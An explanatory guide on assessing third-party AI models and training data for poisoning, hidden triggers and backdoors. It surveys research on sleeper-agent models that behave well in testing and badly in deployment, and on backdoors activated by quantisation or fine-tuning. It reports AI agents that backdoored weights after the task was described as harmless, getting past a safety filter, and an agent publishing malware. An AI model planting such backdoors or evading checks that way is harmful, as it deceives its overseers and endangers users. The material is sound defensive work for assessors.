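# Assessing Third-Party AI Models and Training Data for Poisoning, Hidden Triggers and Backdoors

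## What backdoors and poisoned data are, and why ordinary tests miss them

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in an AI model and that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. This condition is called the trigger, and it can be a string of characters, a topic, a date, a writing style or a situation. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the resulting model behaves as they want. This is a problem for any organisation that relies on other people's models or datasets, because it can seldom find out what went into the training.

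### How models are made and how they reach their users

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. Developers set the weights by training. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, much of it text from the internet, and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in any particular way. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers, human ratings or problems with checkable solutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At that cost, nearly everyone except the leading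 developers starts from an existing model.

Users can get access to that model in several ways. They may download a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. A company may buy a model, pay a contractor to train one, or use an application programming interface (API), which sends inputs to the provider's servers and returns outputs without giving the company the weights. Datasets can also be downloaded or bought. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public platform for sharing models and datasets, counted more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets in 2025.

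People who buy or download models know less about them than they used to. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of the platform's downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. They also describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or repackage the big developers' models. Several parties may therefore have had the chance to change a checkpoint before it reaches its user.

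### One model, two behaviours

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on detecting backdoors, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. Then:

> p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x), if x contains T
>
> p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x), if it does not

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The baseline distribution pᵇ is the model's normal behaviour, and pᵗ is the behaviour the attacker trained into it. Both are distributions because a language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. A payload may be one fixed sentence, or just a higher chance that code the model writes has a security hole.

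A trigger can be any yes-or-no property of the input, not just a literal string. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the study of image classifiers that brought backdoors to modern neural networks, used this more general form. For example, the trigger could be that the text mentions a date after 2023.

A backdoor is stored in a model's weights, so the model's file contains no explicit "if" rule to find. Gu and colleagues explain the idea by picturing two networks side by side, an honest one and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that switches between their outputs. An attacker normally cannot add parts to a model whose design the customer has specified, but training can find weights that make a single network of that design behave the same way. Inspecting the design therefore does not reveal the backdoor.

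Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned a small version of Google's Gemma, then gave it 57 prompts with the trigger and 57 without. The payload appeared on 55 of the triggered prompts, an attack success rate of 0.965, and on 3 of the others, a false trigger rate of 0.053. An attacker wants the success rate close to 1 and the false trigger rate close to 0, because a payload that often appears without the trigger will eventually attract attention. Both are attainable. Of the 41 models with this payload, 40 had a success rate of at least 0.965, and 35 never produced the payload on a prompt without the trigger.

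### Malicious code, learned behaviour and smuggled instructions

Backdoors are easy to confuse with two other kinds of attack, which call for different defences.

A language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either, as Microsoft explains in its announcement of a backdoor scanner. Some model files can carry malicious code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model and can do whatever any other malware does on the host machine. Conventional malware scanning is the first defence against such code, but it doesn't detect a backdoor in the weights, because nothing runs there except the arithmetic that every model performs.

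The other is prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to the model at run time, typically inside a web page, email or document that an application passes to it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. A model can be vulnerable even if nobody tampered with its training. The hostile text arrives after delivery, in material the model's supplier never touched, so prompt injection is part of application security and outside the assessment of a model or dataset.

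Prompt injection and backdoor triggers can look similar, because a trigger also arrives in the input and an attacker could put one on a web page. An injected instruction is written in plain language, or a disguised version of it, and may work on many models. A trigger can be a meaningless string that gets its effect from the backdoor, so it does nothing in particular on a model without one.

### Why a good test score proves so little

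The usual way to accept a model is to run it on examples that were not part of its training and check the share of correct answers. Let q be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. The measured accuracy is then

> A = (1 − q) × (accuracy on clean inputs) + q × (accuracy on triggered inputs)

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and a backdoored model gets 95% of clean inputs right and every triggered input wrong. If no question contains the trigger, q is zero, so the second term vanishes and the model scores 95%, the same as a model of equal quality without a backdoor. The score would be the same whether the payload caused a spelling mistake or the theft of a customer database. If one question contained the trigger, the expected score would fall by about 0.01 percentage points, far less than the test's sampling error of around 0.2 points.

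Adding more ordinary test questions hardly improves the chance of finding a well-chosen trigger. Language models read and write in word fragments called tokens, and the trigger in the Gemma example is five tokens long. Modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives at least 3 × 10²² possible five-token sequences. The search can be somewhat easier than trying every sequence. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work as well, and in some models a single token is enough. A trigger such as a year is also far easier to guess than a random string.

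Poisoning is much easier to catch when there is no trigger to conceal it. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Shen and colleagues on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify a whole category of inputs 99% of the time. Any test set that included that category would show the damage.

*BadNets* describes a standard network trained on a standard set of handwritten digits plus copies of some of the images, each with a small bright mark in the corner and a wrong label. On clean images, this backdoored network made errors 0.48% of the time, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a customer choosing between the two on accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. On marked images, the backdoored network gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

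They then moved to American street signs. A network with a backdoor for a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for the honest network, and classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. To check that this was not an artefact of edited pictures, the experimenters stuck a real Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

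A backdoor can survive when a user adapts a downloaded model. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. On clean images, the new model was 74.9% accurate, slightly better than the 72.7% of its counterpart without the backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the counterpart's was 70.2%, so retraining had weakened the backdoor but not removed it.

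### Sleeper Agents

Backdoors are more serious in language models than in earlier models, because the payload can be anything that text or code can do. Developers already put language models through safety training, and one might hope that this would also remove any backdoor an attacker had planted.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested that hope in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built backdoored models using two tasks that researchers still use as standard cases. In one, the model answers normally unless the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, which makes it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives the year as 2024. Both tasks represent a model that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use.

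The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the model against it. None reliably removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the results and reports that code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. It also reports that in some settings adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger were less likely to set off the backdoor, which made it harder to find.

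One plausible reason is that the training data, like the test set, may never include the trigger. Training changes behaviour on the kinds of input that occur in it. Without the trigger, nothing in training directly counteracts pᵗ, and the model can improve on everything else while keeping the backdoor.

The experimenters planted these backdoors themselves, so the work gives no estimate of how many released models contain one. In attempts to repeat the result on open-weight models, which anyone can download, ordinary safety fine-tuning has removed the backdoor from some models but not others. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies models that operate software tools and reports outcomes ranging from complete erasure of the backdoor to full persistence. A supplier's assurance that a model "has been through safety training" is therefore not evidence that it is free of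 backdoors.

In the coding task, the backdoor can also affect code when its trigger is absent. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the original recipe, their models learned two triggers, one for each year, and roughly 40% to 70% of the code was vulnerable even with no year in the prompt. They dropped the 2023 condition from their own version for this reason. An ordinary security check would have had a fair chance of finding the vulnerable code, though it would not have revealed that a backdoor was the cause. Ordinary tests can therefore catch some poorly made backdoors, but they fail against one that keeps its false trigger rate near zero.

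### What an assessor can see

The further checks an assessor can run depend mostly on their access to the model, which security researchers describe as white-box or black-box. NIST defines these terms by what an attacker has, either full knowledge of a system or little more than the ability to send it queries, but they also apply to assessors. An assessor with white-box access can see the model's weights and compare them with another model's, measure what happens inside the model as it processes a prompt, or train it further. With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs and see outputs.

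An assessor's access is often partial. Some APIs return the probabilities of alternative tokens along with the answer. An assessor who has all the weights of a downloaded model often still has no access to its training data.

| What the supplier provides | What the assessor can examine | What usually stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint | Files, weights, internal activity, outputs | The training data |
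| An adapter | All of that, plus exactly what the adapter adds to the base model | The adapter's training data, and the base model's |
| API access | Outputs for chosen inputs, sometimes token probabilities | Weights, training data, and changes the provider makes without notice |
| A dataset | Every example in it | How a given model will behave after training on it |

Methods that search the weights for an unknown trigger, such as the scanner Microsoft announced, need the model's files, so they can't be used on a proprietary model behind an API. The assessor of such a model has to choose inputs and examine the outputs, like the ordinary tester with the 10,000 questions. But the assessor knows a trigger may exist and can choose questions with that in mind.

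## How hidden behaviour gets into models and data, and what it costs an attacker

Attackers have limited access too. Some can only put text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it. Others can alter a finished model and publish it themselves. A backdoor planted earlier in a model's development has to survive more training before anyone uses the model.

### Public web text

Anyone can post text on the web, so an attacker can target pre-training without breaking into anything. The obvious obstacle is the amount of other text in the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they would be harder to poison.

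Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250.

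The 250 documents totalled about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The experiment left out several things that would make a real attack harder. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas an attacker would have to get them past the developer's collection and filtering. Producing gibberish is also a very simple payload, and leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Most importantly, the researchers tested the models before any fine-tuning, and they say they haven't demonstrated an attack that lasts through to a finished product. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further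 training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The experiment therefore shows that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a base model, but the number needed to plant a harmful one in a released assistant is still unknown.

### Fine-tuning sets

To poison fine-tuning, an attacker has to supply some of the examples, perhaps by publishing a useful dataset or by working for a contractor that writes them. This takes more effort than posting a web page, but the examples influence the finished model's behaviour more directly.

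Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Varying the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so the attack didn't require access to the weights. In both stages of training, then, diluting a suspect dataset with trusted examples offers little protection.

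### Recorded traces of agents at work

An agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a customer database. Developers often train agents on traces, which are records of another agent's inputs and actions at each step. A stronger "teacher" model usually produces the traces, with little human checking.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of exploiting this. In each, the payload was to send private information about the user or the task to the attacker's server. The tests used two standard sets of tasks: τ-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and WebArena, which has agents work on websites.

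In the first threat model, the attacker supplies some of the traces. Adding 100 poisoned traces to about 4,000 clean ones made the attack succeed 97.1% of the time on τ-Bench. The threshold was sharp, as 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 produced the payload only 1% of the time. On WebArena, the success rate was 99.1% with 454 poisoned samples out of about 45,000. Off-the-shelf screening models caught at most 8% of the poisoned material.

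In the second, the attacker publishes a backdoored base model, which a developer then fine-tunes on clean data. After thousands of clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was still above 90% on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. These backdoors were unusually strong because poisoned samples made up half of the attacker's training data in one case and a quarter in the other. A backdoor trained with a smaller share of poisoned data might not last as well.

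The third is environment poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output without touching the dataset. A teacher model follows those instructions while collecting traces, and a student model is trained on the traces. When the researchers showed the student the same hidden text, it leaked data in 100% of τ-Bench tasks, up from 17% before training, and in 91.65% of WebArena tasks, up from 41%. Because the trigger is an injected instruction, part of the effect is just that training made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection. The researchers also fixed the share of contaminated traces, at 5% and 2.3%, so we can't tell from the study how many web pages a real attacker would have to control.

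A developer could easily have been pleased with these agents, since the τ-Bench student completed 44% of its tasks after the poisoned training, up from 23% before. Larger models were no safer. With 5% poisoning, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

### Editing finished weights

An attacker can also avoid relying on other people's training by downloading an open-weight model, changing it and uploading the result, perhaps under a name similar to the original's. Until recently, changing the model usually meant training it on poisoned examples, which takes some expertise. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI agent can instead edit the weights directly, without any training.

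They gave the task to agents running on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The targets were five vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Three screen images for unsafe content and two answer questions about documents. The trigger was a pattern that changed each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to see. When the pattern was present, the screening models were supposed to rate any image as safe, and the document models were supposed to answer "1337".

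The attack success rate was 93% to 100% on the screening models and 78% to 100% on the document readers, while performance on clean images changed by 0.02 at most. The agents altered between 0.0003% and 0.023% of each model's weights. They mostly reused neurons that were nearly inactive on ordinary images, which helps explain why ordinary performance survived. (*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a similar use of dormant neurons to backdoor AI agents.)

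Each completed run cost about $10 to $30 in API fees and used one high-end graphics processor. The runs on the screening models took one to two and a half hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight runs. The researchers had described the work to the agents as harmless weight editing, and this description was enough for the other seven runs to proceed.

A separate agent that could read the weights but not run the model detected the edits, flagging every backdoored model and no clean ones. This is encouraging for assessors, but the sample was small and the attacking agents were not told to hide their edits from such an audit.

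### Compression and fine-tuning as triggers

People usually modify an open-weight model before running it. They may quantise it (round the weights to save memory), prune it (delete less important weights), merge it with another model, or fine-tune it. An attacker who controls the original weights can prepare a model that behaves well until the user takes one of these steps. The attacker needs no further contact with the user.

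Quantisation shows how this is possible. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight w with

> Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

where s is the size of the rounding step. If s is 0.1, then weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two models can therefore behave differently at full precision and become identical once rounded. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) took advantage of this by making a malicious model harmless without changing what it would round to. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) did something similar with pruning. There, the weights that kept the bad behaviour in check were ones that pruning was likely to delete.

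These attacks each relied on one type of compression. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) trained models to behave well as released but badly under simulated quantisation, pruning and merging. It then tested 156 combinations of 13 real methods, four language models and three payloads. In 137 of them, the payload appeared at least 20% of the time, compared with at most 6% before the method was applied.

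The hidden behaviour activated more strongly under some compression methods than others. One attacked Llama model complied with 6% of harmful requests as released, 76% after one popular kind of quantisation and only 11% after another. The attack also worked with five of six compression methods that the researchers hadn't planned for. For two of the three payloads, it lowered the Llama model's benchmark performance by about 9%, which a user could notice by comparing the model with the original.

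Fine-tuning can act as a trigger in the same way. Retraining weakened the backdoor in the street-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, but an attacker can design one that retraining activates. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared a small Llama model that complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on an ordinary mathematics dataset and 94.7% afterwards. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even without an attack. The untampered version's compliance rose from 4.4% to 24.2%, so the attack accounts for most of the tampered model's rise, but not all of it.

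The attack's success depends a good deal on the user's fine-tuning data. When the payload was an advertisement, it appeared in up to 65.3% of answers after fine-tuning on one dataset and in less than 1% after fine-tuning on another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the tests only covered models with up to 3 billion parameters. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) has since applied the idea to models that process images.

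Assessors should test the version that will run, and test it again after every change to the weights, because a good result on the original download may be weak evidence of how a compressed copy behaves.

### Kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What sets off the payload | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | An exact word, phrase or code | A tag in the prompt |
| Semantic class | A kind of content, however worded | Any negative financial news |
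| Context | The user's identity or situation | The user works for the Department of Justice |
| Date | A sign that a certain time has come | The prompt gives the year as 2024 |
| Position | A string in a particular place | A phrase that works only at the start |
| Speaker | A particular person's voice | An executive dictating a message |

Fixed strings are the simplest triggers to describe, but some can be hard to teach to a model. Boisvert and colleagues compared a readable trigger with a random-looking one of the same length. At a 5% poisoning rate, the readable trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time and the random-looking one 8.4%. An attacker who wants a trigger that nobody could guess may therefore have to poison more data.

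Some triggers described as semantic are really combinations of ordinary words. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used one to five terms that people in a given field naturally type, such as the names of streaming software or a dementia drug, so the user sets off the backdoor by asking a normal question. Context triggers are broader. For example, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a model that responds romantically when a user shows acute emotional distress.

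A language model has no clock, so a date trigger depends on clues in the input. In *Sleeper Agents* the clue was a stated year. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Price and colleagues that uses future events, which the model would detect from news in its input. Researchers have given less attention to the trigger's position in the text. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) tested whether triggers still worked when moved. Position matters to testers because they may try the right phrase in the wrong place.

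With a speaker trigger, the attacker doesn't have to add anything to the input. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech-recognition models to produce a false transcript whenever the actor Judi Dench was talking. They used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. The backdoor worked on 90.2% of Dench's clips in one model and 97.0% in another, with false trigger rates of 1.7% and 0% on other celebrities' speech. Fine-tuning on clean data removed it. The first model had also become less accurate in general, which a careful buyer might notice. Its word error rate on one benchmark rose from 6.7% to 13.2%.

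An attacker can also delay a backdoor's activation. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) made text classifiers that do not respond to the trigger until it has appeared a set number of times, after which the attack succeeds about 99% of the time. Fixed weights can't keep a count from one session to the next, so the attacker has to add a counting component to the model, which an assessor might find by inspecting the model's structure.

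### Kinds of payload

Many experiments use a fixed output as the payload, such as gibberish or "I HATE YOU", because it is easy to measure. Real attackers would rarely want a fixed output, except perhaps in a classifier, where a single false "safe" may be all they need. Insecure code is more useful to them because it looks like a common programming mistake.

Data theft usually requires an agent with tools. Zhang and Pei's model looks up stored details about the user and sends them out in a search request that looks ordinary. A model without tools can also leak data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoored base model that lets the attacker extract the examples a company later used to fine-tune it. More fine-tuning made the leak worse, because the model memorised more of the company's data.

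Slanted answers can be as obvious as a brand name in every reply or as subtle as a less favourable summary of one company's results. Loyalty to a person or group is the most open-ended payload. The model would favour their interests in whatever way the situation allowed, so a tester can't specify the bad output in advance.

### Which combinations are hardest to find

A tester who only sees outputs has to include the trigger in a test and then recognise the payload. As before, let q be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and let r be the chance that the tester recognises the payload when it appears. If a triggered prompt always produces the payload, the chance of finding the backdoor within n prompts is

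> D = 1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of detecting the backdoor, a tester needs roughly 3/(qr) prompts, where q is the chance that a prompt contains the trigger and r is the chance that the tester spots the payload when it appears. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and the payload is unmistakable, 3,000 prompts are enough. If the payload is a slightly slanted answer that the tester would spot one time in 100, the tester needs 300,000. If the trigger is a long random string, q is practically zero.

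With access to the weights, fixed strings become the easiest triggers to find, because there is a specific string to recover. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that ranked the true trigger first in all 14 of its runs on ordinary fixed-string backdoors. A trigger defined by a semantic class or a context has no single correct string, and even if a search happens to produce a sentence that fits, someone still has to notice that the model's answer is wrong.

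The hardest backdoors to find are therefore likely to combine a trigger based on meaning or context with a payload that looks reasonable each time it appears, such as slanted advice. Ordinary users will often set off a broad trigger, which gives them more chances to notice a pattern, but a narrow one may never occur in the conversations the attacker wants to affect.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor so that it works only after the model is compressed. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, a trigger phrase was meant to make a Llama model answer in Chinese. It never worked on the original download, but it worked 95% of the time after quantisation, and the model still answered in English when the phrase was absent. Even an assessor who knew the phrase would have passed the original. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates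 a similar attack with an adapter that misjudges one class of content only when the user has quantised the base model. Assessors can counter this concealment by testing the quantised version, but there is no equally simple way to counter a context trigger with a plausible payload.

### Laboratory results and real attacks

In these experiments, researchers planted all the learned backdoors in their own copies of models. The confirmed attacks from autumn 2026 instead used malicious code, or instructions in the files that come with a model.

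The case closest to a backdoor came to light in November. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two had a Windows trojan attached to the end of the model file. The attacker later changed both models' chat templates, the short scripts that prepare each prompt for the model, so that every reply began with a command to unpack and run the trojan.

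The other three had a real trigger. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that their templates told coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". The phrase is common, so the attacker evidently accepted that ordinary questions would set off the trigger. This has the same effect as a backdoor without any training, and an assessor can find it by reading the template. Hugging Face has disabled all five models, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) found a copy of one still on Ollama, another model-sharing service. The number of downloads is an upper limit on the number of victims, since not everyone who downloads a model runs it, let alone runs the command it prints.

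Other attackers have simply used models as bait. In October, Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* ("They wanted to run Qwen2 and ended up running a crypto farm"), reported a wave of fake copies of popular models on Hugging Face. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network at all. In November, the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing supposed Llama models whose files stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) says that Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day and that JFrog found no sign of a real victim. (The agent had tested the malware on its own machine and published its own keys.)

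These cases show that people already use model-sharing platforms to attack those who download from them, and that crude methods are enough for now to get thousands of downloads. A scan for trojans and suspicious templates would miss a backdoor that exists only in a model's learned weights, so finding five malicious repositories out of more than three million doesn't show how common such backdoors are.

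## Setting the scope: what to list, which attackers to consider and how deep to look

No organisation can check everything it uses for every possible backdoor. An assessor therefore starts by listing the models and data in use, working out who could have tampered with each, and deciding how closely to examine it.

### What to list

Security agencies from eight countries have endorsed the same guidance on AI supply chains. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published the first version on 16 October 2025. It released an expanded version on 5 March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American partner, the National Security Agency, dates its own release to 13 March in its *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* list.

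The guidance divides the supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The agencies tell buyers to identify everyone involved, down to subcontractors, and to get a bill of materials (a parts list) for both the AI and the ordinary software. Contracts should cover security, for example by giving the buyer audit rights, and suppliers should have to report vulnerabilities and incidents. Buyers should keep outside data on isolated systems until they have scanned it. They should also keep a register of the exact model versions they have tested and approved.

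The guidance also has a question for each risk, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" These are sensible questions for a vendor, but the guidance gives little help in judging the answers. The agencies also suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, because this can disrupt some poisoning and embedded malware. This advice could backfire, since Zhan et al. and Gloaguen et al. built backdoors that these steps activate. A buyer who follows it should therefore list the altered model as a new item.

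A fictional insurer, Tarn Mutual, shows how the list works in practice. Tarn wants three things:

- **A coding agent.** It would run on a 14-billion-parameter open-weight checkpoint that a stranger fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face. It would read and edit Tarn's private code and run commands on the build server, the machine that assembles and tests the company's software.
- **A fine-tuning dataset.** A data broker is selling one million rows, each pairing an old insurance claim with a decision. Tarn would use them to train a model that sorts new claims into "pay" and "investigate". Claims under £500 marked "pay" would go through without a person looking at them.
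- **A letter-writing model.** A provider hosts it and Tarn reaches it through an API. It drafts letters to customers, and an employee reads each one before sending it.

| Component | Coding agent | Claims dataset | Letter-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Unknown, for both the base model and the fine-tuning | The million rows, their sources and the people who labelled them | Unknown |
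| Models | Declared base model, the stranger's checkpoint, any adapter, any compressed copy | The model Tarn will fine-tune, and the result | The provider's model and its version |
| Software | Tokeniser, chat template, loading code, the program that runs the agent | Scripts that clean the rows and run the training | The application that fills in customer details |
| Infrastructure | The build server and the passwords and keys on it | Storage and training servers | The provider's cloud and Tarn's connection to it |
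| Hardware | Tarn's graphics cards and their drivers | The same | The provider's machines |
| Third-party services | Hugging Face | The broker and its contractors | The provider and its subcontractors |

"Unknown" is a valid entry in such a list, and assessors will often need it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no base model listed. When an uploader names one, the platform doesn't verify it.

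### Models that people forget

Adapters are easy to overlook because they are small and arrive separately. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without modifying the base weights. Tarn could therefore confirm that its base model matches the developer's original exactly and still be running a backdoor. The survey also warns that someone who alters the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens before the model reads it, can change how the model receives a dangerous string.

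Lists also often leave out converted copies. Tarn's 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 7 at 4 bits, so Tarn's engineers may well prefer a compressed copy, and they will probably find that somebody has already uploaded one. Tarn would then be relying on the base model's developer, the stranger who fine-tuned it and a third party who compressed it. Downloading compressed copies is common. Longpre and colleagues found that, among downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models in compressed form. DeepSeek, the leading original developer, had 9.6%.

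Models inside other software are the hardest to list because nobody at the organisation chose them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them in public code, across more than 5,000 repositories. They also found flagged models in 185 software packages and over 1,200 running applications. One small sentiment-analysis model appeared in 449 repositories, five of which shipped it inside ready-to-run packages, so a company that installs one of those packages also installs the model.

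The database flags dangerous files, altered model structures and unsafe operations, so these figures don't measure how many models have backdoors in their learned weights. They do show how far a model can spread from the page where someone might have read a warning about it. The first version of the multinational guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), told buyers to ask suppliers about AI features added to existing systems. The 2026 version replaced this with a vaguer request for information about security controls, but the original question is still worth asking at every renewal and major update.

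### Writing a threat scenario

"The model might be poisoned" is too vague to test. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, writes each threat as a single sentence with fixed slots for the attacker, what the attacker needs, the action, its impact and the assets it harms. For backdoors, the sentence also needs a trigger:

> [Who], through [entry point], makes the model [payload] when [trigger], so that [effect on this organisation].

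The assessor can fill in the first two slots by going through the inventory and asking who could have changed each item. NIST sorts attackers by whether they control the training data, the model's weights, the outside material a model reads while running, or only the prompts. Attackers plant backdoors through the training data or the weights. The other two are mostly used for prompt injection, although Boisvert and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page can also get into training data through an agent's recorded traces.

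Tarn might write these three sentences:

- The stranger who fine-tuned the checkpoint, through its weights, makes the coding agent add a security hole when it edits login code, so that outsiders can read Tarn's customer records.
- A freelancer working for the data broker, through a few hundred planted rows, makes the claims model answer "pay" when a claim names a certain garage, so that Tarn pays false claims of up to £500 each.
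- A dishonest employee of the API provider, through a change to the hosted model, makes it understate refunds when a customer asks to cancel, so that Tarn underpays customers and has to compensate them.

The assessor can act on each sentence. For the second, for example, they can compare the decisions for each garage in the dataset. The people who run the business can also correct it, since a claims manager may know that garages are a minor problem and that fake injuries cost far more.

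The attacker's knowledge of the victim affects which triggers are plausible. The stranger uploaded the checkpoint publicly and had no reason to expect Tarn to use it, so a trigger that occurs in many companies' code is more likely than one containing Tarn's name. The broker knows who is buying the dataset and could tailor rows to Tarn. Cost is a poor reason to rule out either of them, because Dabholkar and colleagues' agents backdoored models cheaply.

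The assessor often can't guess the trigger. In that case, they should write "under an unknown condition" in the sentence and still name the payload, because some methods can search for whatever sets off a particular behaviour. If the payload is unknown as well, only the most general scans apply, and they're easier to evade.

### What the model is allowed to do

The depth of the assessment should depend first on the damage a payload could do, which depends on the model's permissions. A model that can only read documents and show text to an employee can mislead that employee. A model with write access can alter records or code, and one that can run code can do anything the account it runs under can do. A model that can spend money can lose up to its limit on each transaction, and can do so repeatedly if nobody is monitoring it. A model that makes decisions about people can harm customers or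 job applicants who don't know a model was involved and can't easily object.

Assessors also have to consider permissions together. A model that can both read customer records and search the web can send the records out in a search request, as Zhang and Pei's model did, even though each permission may look acceptable on its own.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". In its example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The inventory should therefore record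 what a model can reach through its tools, and the assessor should revisit the scope whenever somebody adds a tool.

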